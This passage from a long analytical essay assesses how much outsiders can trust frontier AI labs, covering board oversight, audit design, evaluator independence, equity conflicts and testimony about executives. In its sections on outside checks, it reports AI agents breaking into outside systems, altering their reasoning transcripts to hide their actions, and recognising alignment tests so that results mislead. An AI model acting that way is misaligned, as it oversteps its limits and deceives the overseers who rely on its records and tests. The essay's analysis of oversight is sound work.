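The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it correctly. But they needed people to run the company afterwards, and Microsoft's offer meant that staff could leave without losing their careers. According to Quartz's summary, Toner added that employees heard the only choice was between Altman and the end of OpenAI. She also said that many expected to make a lot of money from a share sale a few months later, which valued the company at $86 billion, and that some feared Altman would retaliate against them. If Toner is right about the money, the equity that OpenAI introduced in 2019 to attract good people helped defeat the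 board that was supposed to limit the influence of profit.

Toner is not a neutral witness, and the directors handled the dismissal badly. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book by the reporter Keach Hagey, says they failed to persuade executives and employees that Altman had to go. They had evidence they could have used. In the winter of 2022, Altman told them that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. According to Fortune (2024), Toner said on a podcast that Altman had made the board's job very difficult for years "by withholding information" and sometimes by lying.

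When Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in 2026, Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. When lawyers asked whether she thought Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Yet in 2023 Murati had signed the letter supporting him. Musk runs a competing AI company, and the jury rejected his suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict did not depend on whether Murati's account of that conversation was accurate.

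Perhaps the directors were wrong to dismiss Altman, and the staff, who knew him better than any outsider did, corrected a mistake. Even so, the board turned out to be unable to remove a chief executive whom the staff and the largest investor wanted to keep. Someone who read the bylaws in October 2023 would have expected the opposite, but a company could have had the same bylaws whether or not its board could remove its leader in practice.

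OpenAI changed its structure in October 2025. Its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that the nonprofit "remains in control" and holds shares worth about $130 billion. The campaign Not For Private Gain had objected to an earlier version of the plan because it removed the cap on investors' profits and, by default, the duty to put the charitable purpose first. The shares also give the nonprofit a reason to want the business to grow. Nobody has tried to use the nonprofit's control against the chief executive since 2023, so outsiders can't tell whether it would work any better now.

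### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has considerable formal power. Its trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them appoint a majority of the company's board, and this right is hard to remove without their consent. Anthropic consults them on changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy and sends them reports on a new model's capabilities and safeguards before releasing it. An Anthropic employee who defended the Trust in an online discussion called it a backstop. He trusted the current leaders but thought a legally binding mechanism would matter more as the financial stakes rose and new people took over.

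A critic in the same discussion accepted that the Trust had this power on paper but doubted that it had much in practice. The trustees had other jobs, had taken a long time to appoint their first director, and had not yet chosen as many as they could. The board then consisted of Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and three people from the technology industry, none of them an outside expert on AI safety. The critic suspected that Anthropic's leaders influenced the choice of directors about as much as the trustees did.

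The employee replied that taking a few months to make a good appointment was reasonable, and that critics who had never served on a board tended to misunderstand how boards work. Someone who had prepared papers for boards agreed that the number of filled seats was a poor measure, since a board may keep a list of people it could appoint in an emergency. The critic answered that ordinary boards do very little, and that a company building what may be the most dangerous technology in history needs more than an ordinary board.

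They also disagreed about a TIME article, which reported that Anthropic's general counsel had repeatedly told investors that what happened at OpenAI could not happen to them. The employee said the article was wrong on several points. If the report is accurate, though, the company was reassuring investors about the same thing that worries people who want the Trust to be strong.

The Trust's record so far cannot settle whether its trustees are strong or weak. If Anthropic's leaders behaved well, strong trustees would have no reason to overrule them, and weak trustees would not overrule them anyway. The lack of any overruling is therefore about equally likely in either case, a likelihood ratio close to 1. OpenAI's board also looked strong until it tried to use its power.

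Some governance changes would be informative even without a crisis. The critic suggested full-time trustees with their own staff, and a safety researcher who would work inside Anthropic but be employed by the Trust, so that the company could not dismiss them. Another suggestion was that Amodei tell employees in advance that he would not fight the board if it tried to remove him, and that they shouldn't either. That would address what went wrong at OpenAI, where staff loyal to Altman defeated a board that had the legal authority to remove him.

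After examining the structure closely and finding it weak, the critic still considered Anthropic the best governed of the companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. The critic based this judgment on a good personal impression of Amodei and other executives, formed partly through private acquaintance, rather than on the Trust.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Directors and trustees cannot use their power well if the chief executive controls what they know, as Toner said Altman did. Audits are supposed to provide information from someone else. The best experiment on whether audits do this comes from factories in Gujarat, India.

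Since 1996 Gujarat's more polluting plants have had to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollution in the plant's air and wastewater, and reports the readings to the state regulator. The regulator re-certifies auditors every two years and can ban those who file false reports, and no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But each plant chooses and pays its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, or roughly $480 at the time, though a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

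Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half the plants at random and changed four things for them:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
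3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers'. It ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also re-measured some plants under the old system, where auditors did not know their readings might be checked. For soot and dust, the auditors had reported 7% of these plants above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

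The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new one, so better auditors don't explain the drop. Someone who had interviewed these auditors would have formed a single opinion of each firm's honesty, and that opinion would have been wrong about the firm's work under one of the two systems.

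Plants under the new system then became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. Most of the reduction came from water pollution at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, and trimming the most extreme readings lowers the average effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants had the most to lose from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten.

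These figures allow a rough comparison with impressions. Under the old system, about 44% of readings were really over the limit, and auditors reported 29 of those 44 points as compliant, or 65%. If they always reported a clean reading as clean, a favourable audit had a likelihood ratio of

1 / 0.65 ≈ 1.5

Under the new system, the engineers found about 38.5% of readings over the limit, and auditors passed only about 5.4 points of them, or 14%. The ratio becomes

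1 / 0.14 ≈ 7

The ordinary audit, with its certificates and rotation rules, was about as informative as a decent job interview. The reformed audit was far more informative, even though the auditors measured the same pollutants in the same way.

The researchers introduced the first three changes together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Random assignment might achieve little if plants could still pay the auditor secretly, and re-checks might not help much if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to find customers. The pollution that auditors reported rose sharply when payments for accuracy began, which is some evidence that those payments had an effect of their own. False reports also continued. Auditors under the new system placed 39% of soot and dust readings just below the limit, while the engineers found 14% in that range.

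### How honest auditors become biased

An auditor in Gujarat who reported a measurement without taking it knew the report was false. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that such conscious corruption is probably the exception among professional accountants. They describe "moral seduction", in which pressures on auditors build so gradually that most never notice how far their judgment has shifted.

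The pressure on auditors has three main sources. A company can replace its auditor after a critical report, auditors often go on to work for companies they have audited, and accounting firms sell other services to the same clients. By 1999, such services brought in 66% of the major firms' revenue. Under this pressure, auditors give more weight to evidence that favours the client and examine unfavourable evidence more critically, even when they sincerely try to be fair. Auditors also usually only approve or reject the client's figures, which helps the client because people are more willing to accept someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves.

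Moore and his co-authors imagine this developing over four years. In the first year, the auditor accepts a practice at the edge of what the rules allow. In the second, the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting that the first decision was doubtful. In the third, the auditor approves a clear violation, hoping that the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth, the auditor and client are both hiding what they did. NASA engineers came to tolerate damaged O-rings in similar steps, although they had no client to please.

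*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested part of this theory on 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. Each read five difficult cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second group 21%. Nobody paid them to favour anyone, and the consent form they signed had "bias" in its title. Most also had good reason to be careful, since they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the firm that collapsed after failing to stop the fraud at Enron.

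The difference was modest, and the cases were imaginary. When the auditors estimated the right figures themselves, the gap between the groups could have been due to chance. But the researchers then ran experiments in which people argued for the buyer or seller of a company, then privately estimated its value. They were paid a small amount if their estimate was close to that of impartial experts. Their private estimates were biased too, which suggests that they believed what they had argued.

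This limits what an outsider can learn from an evaluator's reputation for integrity. In 2000 a representative of the accounting profession told US regulators that its members "would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being". He may well have meant it, but Moore and colleagues thought such testimony deserves scepticism because biased auditors would say the same. Their argument applies equally to AI evaluators and to lab staff who hold shares.

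Disclosing a conflict of interest is a popular remedy, but it can make advice more biased, because advisers may feel freer to give biased advice once they have warned the client. Clients also have trouble working out how much to discount the advice. Moore and colleagues preferred to remove the conflicts. They proposed that auditors sell no other services, never take jobs with clients, and make their own assessments instead of simply approving the client's figures. A committee of the client's board, rather than its managers, would hire the auditors for a fixed term, during which the client could not dismiss them. Moore and colleagues also discuss a proposal for companies to buy insurance against errors in their accounts. The insurer would choose the auditor, and would want an accurate one because it would have to pay for any errors.

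Internal checks need similar protection. Arthur Andersen had a Professional Standards Group to hold its auditors to high standards, but the firm's leaders overruled the group's advice on Enron.

### What makes an audit informative

The evidence from Gujarat and from accounting suggests four questions to ask about any audit. The last column of the table applies them to an organisation that tests AI models.

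| Question | Old system in Gujarat | New system | What to ask about an AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund, at a fixed rate | Would a bad report cost it money, or access to the next model? |
| Who chooses? | The plant | The researchers, at random | Could the lab replace it with someone more lenient? |
| What can the auditor see? | The plant, on dates fixed beforehand | The same, but engineers repeat some measurements without warning | Can it examine models that the lab uses only internally? |
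| Who gets the results? | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | Can it publish without the lab's approval? |

Access is the easiest of these to overlook, since a careful audit of the wrong thing can look reassuring. FTX's auditors did not examine the trading firm that held its customers' money. Publication matters less when a regulator receives the report and acts on it, as happened in Gujarat, where nobody had to publish the readings. Without such a regulator, an unpublished warning may have no effect.

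### Outside checks on frontier models

METR, which tests AI models, depends on labs for access. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let it see the model's reasoning and shared sensitive information about the model. But METR disclosed in its report that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text before publication. The greater access came with less freedom to report, which is one reason to discount a favourable report somewhat. METR's financial and personal ties to the industry are another, even if its researchers are entirely sincere.

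The British government funds the UK AI Security Institute, so the institute doesn't lose a customer when it publishes a harsh report. It has tested models before their release and with their safeguards switched off. On 1 December 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, and said that this supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating of their hacking ability. That is strong evidence of what the models can do, because a model cannot break into a network by luck every time, but it is much harder to get evidence that a model *will not* do something.

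Some of the risk also arises in places that outside evaluators seldom examine. In a briefing reported in *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI said that models inside the labs have often not gone through much safety testing, and that the tests labs publish may not represent how people actually use the models. OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off in the test from which its agents broke into Hugging Face, and its monitoring did not flag what they were doing. Anthropic's models were also running without the monitoring used on public versions when they broke into outside systems. An evaluator who tested only the released versions could have given both companies an accurate and favourable report.

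Even with full records, investigators may not be able to tell what happened. Manning said that OpenAI's agents had tried to hide their actions by altering the transcripts of their reasoning, and Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the records "super, super unreliable".

The European Union can now demand more than labs volunteer. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over their models' break-ins. But some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers the tests in which the break-ins happened. If they are right, the Commission's powers don't cover the models that Chan was worried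 about.

Amodei's legislative proposals of November 2026 would go further, with compulsory outside testing and evaluators working inside the labs. Being inside would solve much of the access problem, but the experience of accountants suggests that evaluators who work alongside a lab's staff for years, eat with them and perhaps hope to join them are likely to start seeing ambiguous results as the lab does. Evaluators would need an employer that the lab could not influence, and probably a limit on how long each of them stayed.

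None of these arrangements can stop a model from recognising a test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Gujarat's plants had a similar advantage because they knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day.

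A calculation with invented figures shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a safe model always passes a test and that a dangerous model passes 30% of the time when it does not suspect anything. Passing then has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3. Now suppose that the dangerous model suspects a test 96% of the time and always behaves well when it does. It will pass

0.96 + 0.04 × 0.3 = 97.2%

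of the time, and the ratio falls to 1 / 0.972, or about 1.03. The test would be less informative than a visitor's impression of whether an engineer is telling the truth.

This is the worst case, because a model that considers whether it is being tested may not be confident that it is, and may behave the same way regardless. Evaluators can also study records of how a model behaves in real work, which are closer to Gujarat's unannounced visits. But the figure means that a clean result on an alignment test deserves much less weight than it would if the model had believed the situation was real.

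### Equity and competition

Lab employees' shares give them the same kind of conflict as an auditor who needs to keep a client. The Anthropic employee who thought equity hardly affected their decisions gave some evidence for this, a legally binding pledge to donate half of it to charity. Giving shares away removes the selfish motive, but not the whole conflict. Anthropic adds three shares for every one that its earlier employees pledge, up to half of their holding. If an employee pledges shares worth $1 million, charities stand to receive $4 million, and a decision that halves the share price costs those charities $2 million. Someone who cares a great deal about them may find that harder to accept than a personal loss.

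Paying safety staff entirely in cash would reduce the conflict. Carlsmith considered refusing equity when he joined Anthropic but accepted it for the time being. He noted that a salary can also make people reluctant to cause trouble, and that if only safety researchers gave up equity, talented people might choose better-paid work on making models more capable. Others in the discussion thought that spending every day with colleagues who share a belief probably distorts judgment more than money does. One person saw an advantage in equity, because colleagues find an employee who argues for a costly delay more convincing if that employee would lose money too.

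The most natural defence of lab staff is that they would die in a catastrophe like everyone else, so they have the strongest possible reason to prevent one. Consider an engineer with shares worth $5 million, again with invented figures. Three more months of testing would lower their value by 10%, or $500,000, and would reduce the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. If the engineer values their own survival at $10 million, the benefit to them is

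0.001 × $10 million = $10,000

which is a fiftieth of what they would lose. Yet for a world of eight billion people, the same reduction in risk is equivalent to saving eight million lives. Self-interest would favour the tests only if they reduced the risk by more than 5 percentage points.

The defence is therefore convincing for large and obvious dangers but weak for small or uncertain ones. Most people also care about their families and about strangers, and an engineer who counted everyone's survival would choose the tests immediately if they believed the estimate of 0.1 points. But nobody can measure such a number, and someone with a motive to think it is zero can easily find arguments that it is. One commenter on Carlsmith's post said that anyone whom money could sway on such a question was the wrong person for the job. Another replied that it would rarely be obvious that human survival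 was at stake, and that honourable people also rationalise when the facts are unclear.

Competition makes the rationalisation easier, partly because the rationalisation is sometimes correct. If a rival will release a similar model next month anyway, three months of extra testing may hardly reduce the risk to the world. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was speaking only for himself, said that if he ran a lab and was unsure whether its model was dangerous, whether he paused would depend mainly on what a pause could accomplish. It might persuade governments and other companies to act, or they might laugh and carry on. That is a sensible way to decide, but it replaces a question about the model, which an outside evaluator could at least try to check, with a political forecast. The lab's leaders make that forecast themselves, and they hold more shares than anyone else at the company.

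## When evidence from people is strong

Evidence from people is strong when someone who was lying, or who had nothing to report, would probably not have produced it. Personal sacrifices often pass this test. Few employees would give up shares to criticise an AI company unless they were sincere, so doing this is better evidence than how the same employee comes across over dinner. Accounts of specific events that other people can check also often pass, as do statements that someone made before there was any money in making them.

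### Acts that cost something

The economist Michael Spence developed the theory of costly signals in the 1970s, using university degrees as an example. Even if a course teaches nothing useful, an employer can learn something about a graduate's ability from the degree, as long as able students find the course much easier to finish than less able ones do.

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that the refusal could have cost Kokotajlo $2 million in equity. OpenAI later dropped such clauses after a public outcry, but he could not count on that when he refused.

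Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of researchers who think their company is endangering humanity would risk $2 million to be free to say so. Among researchers who don't think so, perhaps 0.1% would do the same, because they were angry with a manager or objected to such clauses on principle. The likelihood ratio in favour of sincere alarm is then

0.05 / 0.001 = 50

The refusal is therefore strong evidence that Kokotajlo believed his own warnings, but much weaker evidence that they were right. According to Alexander, Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, and people can give up a lot of money for a mistaken belief. An outsider can learn more about OpenAI from the clause than from the refusal, because the company chose to make departing staff weigh their money against their freedom to criticise it.

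Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and said he was leaving the industry. After three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, he wrote that "Neither company is acting responsibly", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that staff must stay for six before their shares vest. If he had only wanted a different job, he could have waited two more months for his shares.

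Coxon did get attention in return, with more than 115 million views of his announcement within about a day. Attention can be a reward even for people who care little about money, though he could hardly have expected so much of it. He also still holds equity in OpenAI, which might benefit from damage to a rival. But he accused OpenAI of the same recklessness, so he probably wasn't trying to profit from his shares.

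His resignation is less informative about Anthropic. Coxon told Mills that in his four months there he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, which is mildly favourable evidence. He was worried about what would happen later, because "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". So his charge of irresponsibility is a judgment about racing to build such systems at all, which an outsider can assess without working at either company.

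A single resignation is also weak evidence about a large company because someone is likely to resign in any case. Suppose that 1,000 employees understand the risks well enough to leave over them, and that each has a 0.5% chance of doing so in a given year if the company is reckless and a 0.2% chance if it is careful. The chance that at least one leaves is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

at the reckless company and

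1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

at the careful one. The ratio is about 1.15, the same as for an impression of honesty in the lie-detection experiments. Counting resignations is more useful. On the same figures, a year with exactly five of them is about five times as probable at the reckless company.

The day after Coxon's announcement, Hubinger, who had vouched for Anthropic's engineers in 2023, wrote that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Stanciuc quotes him as saying that he believes Anthropic "is trying its best" but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". One would expect an employee to praise his employer. The admission is much stronger evidence, because Anthropic was about ten weeks from selling shares to the public and the lack of a plan seems unlikely to attract buyers. It also concerns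 the third link in the argument from impressions, whether the company's conduct makes its AI safe, which a visitor can't judge from anyone's character.

### Testimony with names and dates

Colleagues can also describe what someone did. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of the *New Yorker* reported on documents that two former OpenAI leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, had compiled about Sam Altman. Sutskever gathered about 70 pages of internal messages and personnel documents for the board, according to Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire*, which also says the reporters conducted more than 100 interviews. According to Tech Brew, Amodei took over 200 pages of notes while he worked at OpenAI and concluded that "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". The reporters called the documents "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", as quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker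 investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

Fortune (2025) repeated an account by the journalist Karen Hao in which Sutskever said Altman should not be the person with "the finger on the button" for artificial general intelligence, and Mira Murati told staff she wasn't comfortable with Altman leading them to it. These general opinions are more informative than a visitor's impression because both speakers had worked with Altman for years, but nobody can check a feeling of discomfort. The memos identify conversations, people and messages, so a director who doubted a claim could ask the other person in the conversation what had happened.

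Lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath about his memo on 1 October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he says that the independent directors asked him to collect screenshots after he had talked to them about Altman. The 52-page memo he sent them began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it in a self-deleting email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought that if Altman knew about the discussions with the directors, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

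The questioning also exposed the memo's weaknesses. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever had repeated a claim that Altman had lost an earlier job, at the start-up investor Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, and he never asked that executive about it. He had also written that Greg Brockman was "essentially fired" from the payments company Stripe. When a lawyer asked why he hadn't checked this with Brockman, he said it hadn't occurred to him.

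In the memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior colleague, thought of sending a new model to OpenAI's internal safety board. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether the model had gone through the board. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that second-hand reports are a reason to investigate further. At the 2026 trial, Murati testified that Altman had misled her about whether a model could skip that board, apparently the same incident. This made the accusation much stronger, because the person Altman had allegedly misled was now describing it under oath.

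Sutskever relied so heavily on Murati that the two of them count as little more than one witness on the matters she told him about. Amodei's notes are more independent, because he left OpenAI in 2020, three years before Sutskever wrote the memo. Amodei now runs Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, but he took the notes before it existed. He may have had other motives, though. Alexander describes him as leading a pro-safety faction at OpenAI that usually lost to a pro-business faction under Brockman, and people in a long feud tend to record their opponents' worst moments. A patient critic could probably fill many pages about a difficult but honest chief executive, so the incidents that someone else has confirmed deserve more weight than the number of pages.

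Altman disputed the portrait. According to NonZero Newsletter, he called the *New Yorker* article "incendiary" in a blog post about a firebomb attack on his house a few days after its publication. The Decoder reports that he also admitted that he had been "conflict-averse" and had mishandled OpenAI's old board. His aversion to conflict might explain some of the complaints without any plan to deceive, since a person who avoids conflict may tell two colleagues what each wants to hear. But a director who relies on that person for information about a model's safety would be misinformed even if that person did not intend to deceive.

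In May 2026, Altman told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). An honest chief executive and a dishonest one would be about equally likely to say this, so it has a likelihood ratio of about 1. A detailed rebuttal of one incident, supported by messages, would be much stronger evidence.

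### Warnings from before there was money in them

When AI companies' leaders warn that AI could kill everyone, some critics suspect a trick to make their products sound powerful or to bring in regulation that would hurt smaller competitors. In October 2026, Alexander argued that these critics must be wrong because the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies.

His main example is Amodei. On 27 October 2013, Amodei took part in a debate about the dangers of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject. OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist then, and Amodei did not work in technology. The record of the debate is 62 pages long. In July 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he mainly worked on safety, in what was then a team of two. He feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety to be first, and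 hoped they could cooperate. That year he also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body.

Nobody in 2013 could have expected to raise a company's share price by warning about AI. The blog post *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* gives a first-hand account of a growing community of people worried about AI in the San Francisco area in 2012, and of working at a research institute on the problem the following year. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. The survey provides a comparison that is usually missing, because it shows how worried researchers are when most of them have no AI company to promote.

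Together this is very good evidence that Amodei was sincerely worried about AI in 2013 and 2017, and good evidence that he still is. People can change their minds in nine years, especially when their circumstances change as much as his have, but it would be odd for someone to lose a belief and then pretend to still hold it.

Early concern about AI's dangers is not good evidence that Anthropic acts well. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei shared that early worry, yet he came to think that Altman was the problem with OpenAI. Because both leaders had this concern, it can't help an outsider decide which of their companies is safer. It also doesn't distinguish a company that stays careful from one that drifts, because Zarkesh and other critics think that Anthropic's leaders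 drifted while caring a great deal.

Amodei's old statements also provide a standard for judging Anthropic, one he set before he had a company to defend. In 2017 he thought that competing labs might neglect safety and that they ought to cooperate. Anthropic's record on cooperation since then includes both its expensive race with OpenAI and Amodei's call in 2026 for the whole industry to slow down.

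### Why silence and praise are weak

If the people who know a lab best don't criticise it, an outsider may conclude that they have found little to criticise. How reasonable this is depends on how often people who know of a serious problem keep quiet. Suppose, with invented figures, that 15% of former employees who know of one speak publicly, and that 5% of those who don't know of one criticise the company anyway. The ratio for silence, in favour of there being no serious problem, is

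0.95 / 0.85 ≈ 1.1

whereas public criticism has a ratio of 0.15 / 0.05 = 3 in favour of a problem.

Silence from many people would be stronger evidence if each person decided separately whether to speak. If 20 former employees did so, the combined ratio would be about 9. But if all 20 had signed the same non-disparagement agreement, nearly all would stay quiet whatever they knew, and the ratio would stay close to 1. An outsider who hears no complaints should therefore find out whether the company asks departing staff to sign anything, and what they would lose by refusing.

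People outside the labs also have reasons to hold back criticism, though less formal ones. A researcher who hopes to work at a lab, get early access to its models or influence its safety policy may prefer to raise problems in private. *What just happened?*, an essay about people who work on AI alignment, complains of their "lack of criticism of AGI companies until recently". It claims that many of them were committed to almost never pointing out when others misused arguments about how to make AI go well. If so, their lack of criticism in those years is poor evidence that the labs were behaving well.

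Current employees may fear for their jobs. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

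After firing three safety researchers, OpenAI said it had conducted a thorough investigation and found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and said its work required "a high degree of trust" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press). It also told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three, but it did not disclose the specific reasons.

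The three researchers gave their own account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published on 8 October. They denied leaking information about OpenAI's latest models to the press, and pointed out that the resulting article had damaged their own work. Each also answered a more specific concern:

- Korbak said OpenAI had told him, verbally, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. Talking to METR was his job, and the letter says he tried to follow the policies as they then stood.
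- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared.
- Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and had not removed it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

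An outsider cannot tell from these statements who is right. The researchers' account is more detailed, and inventing those details would be risky because OpenAI could contradict some of them from its own records, such as Wang's request to remove her access. But people who lose their jobs have an obvious reason to present their conduct favourably, and a company may have legal reasons not to publish details about former staff. Later events may help. The letter asks OpenAI to keep Altman's promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators lasting access like that of employees. If OpenAI does so, the fear that it dismissed the three to retreat from outside scrutiny will look less plausible.

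Silence from OpenAI's remaining safety staff is now weaker evidence of safety, even if the company was right to dismiss their colleagues. Employees who don't know exactly what those colleagues did wrong can't be sure what is allowed, so their safest response is to say less to outsiders. OpenAI could limit this by publishing clear rules for working with groups such as METR, as the letter recommends.

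Praise from people who have a reason to criticise is much better evidence than praise from loyal staff. Korbak and colleagues wrote that until their last week at OpenAI they could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and that the company encouraged them to consult independent experts. This praise partly helps their case, because it makes the dismissals look like a sudden change, but it still counts for more than the same words from a recruiter. Coxon's remark that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety also counts for more than it would from a recruiter.

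### The case for character

Much of the evidence about companies favours looking at rules and incentives before personalities, but rules always leave some decisions to people. OpenAI's framework sets out what should happen when a model's risk is "high", but someone has to decide whether mixed test results put a model at that level. Two leaders could both follow the same written policy on the same model, even if one was looking for reasons to delay its release and the other for reasons to go ahead.

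People have even more freedom in emergencies. Korbak and colleagues describe the Hugging Face investigation as unprecedented, with internal policies "being developed in real time". For some weeks, the people involved had to decide what to tell outside investigators before the company had settled what they were allowed to say. A careful person would have acted very differently from a careless one, and an outsider could not have learned from any document written in advance which kind of person was in charge.

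Leaders can also change the rules. Anthropic's leaders removed the company's promise to pause, and OpenAI's changed the company's legal structure in 2025. A rule that leaders can rewrite constrains them only as long as they choose to keep it, so an outsider who relies on the rule is also relying on them. Even a rule they can't change works only if directors or trustees have the courage to enforce it.

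These are good reasons to care about character, but they don't make it easier to judge. Sutskever, who had tried to remove a chief executive largely for dishonesty, sounded resigned in his deposition. He expected whoever ends up in charge of artificial general intelligence to be "very good with the way of power", and compared the choice to one between politicians. He thought it would be very hard for anyone like a saint to get there. If he is right, the leaders of frontier labs rose through a competition that rewards skill at winning people over. Unusually scrupulous people would then be rarer among them, and a scheming leader would probably impress a visitor about as much as an honest one.

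Altman testified that he and his co-founders had started OpenAI partly because they thought no one person should control such AI, "no matter how good their intents are". The principle is sound even for someone who trusts a particular leader completely, because leaders can fall ill, change their minds or lose their jobs. His testimony is not evidence that OpenAI has avoided control by one person.

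Character matters most in a few people: the chief executive, those who rate a model's risk and approve its release, whoever leads the investigation after an accident, and the directors or trustees who could overrule the others. A visitor may never meet most of them. Visitors who meet the chief executive usually do so by appointment, when nothing has gone wrong and the executive has had time to prepare. The people who have seen the executive receive bad news or argue about delaying a product are mostly colleagues, many of whom own shares or have signed agreements that discourage them from talking.

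Even a close colleague may not know how someone will behave in a crisis. When Sutskever sent his memo in 2023, he thought the directors should dismiss Altman. Within days of the dismissal, he signed the letter calling for Altman's return. He later testified that he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. A friend who fully understood his opinion of Altman the week before the dismissal could still have been wrong about what he would sign.

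## Combining impressions with other evidence

Someone assessing a frontier lab may have to weigh a pleasant visit, a friend's praise, a published policy and an auditor's report together. A worked example shows how such evidence combines. Its figures are invented, except the likelihood ratio of 1.15 for an impression of honesty, which comes from the lie-detection experiments.

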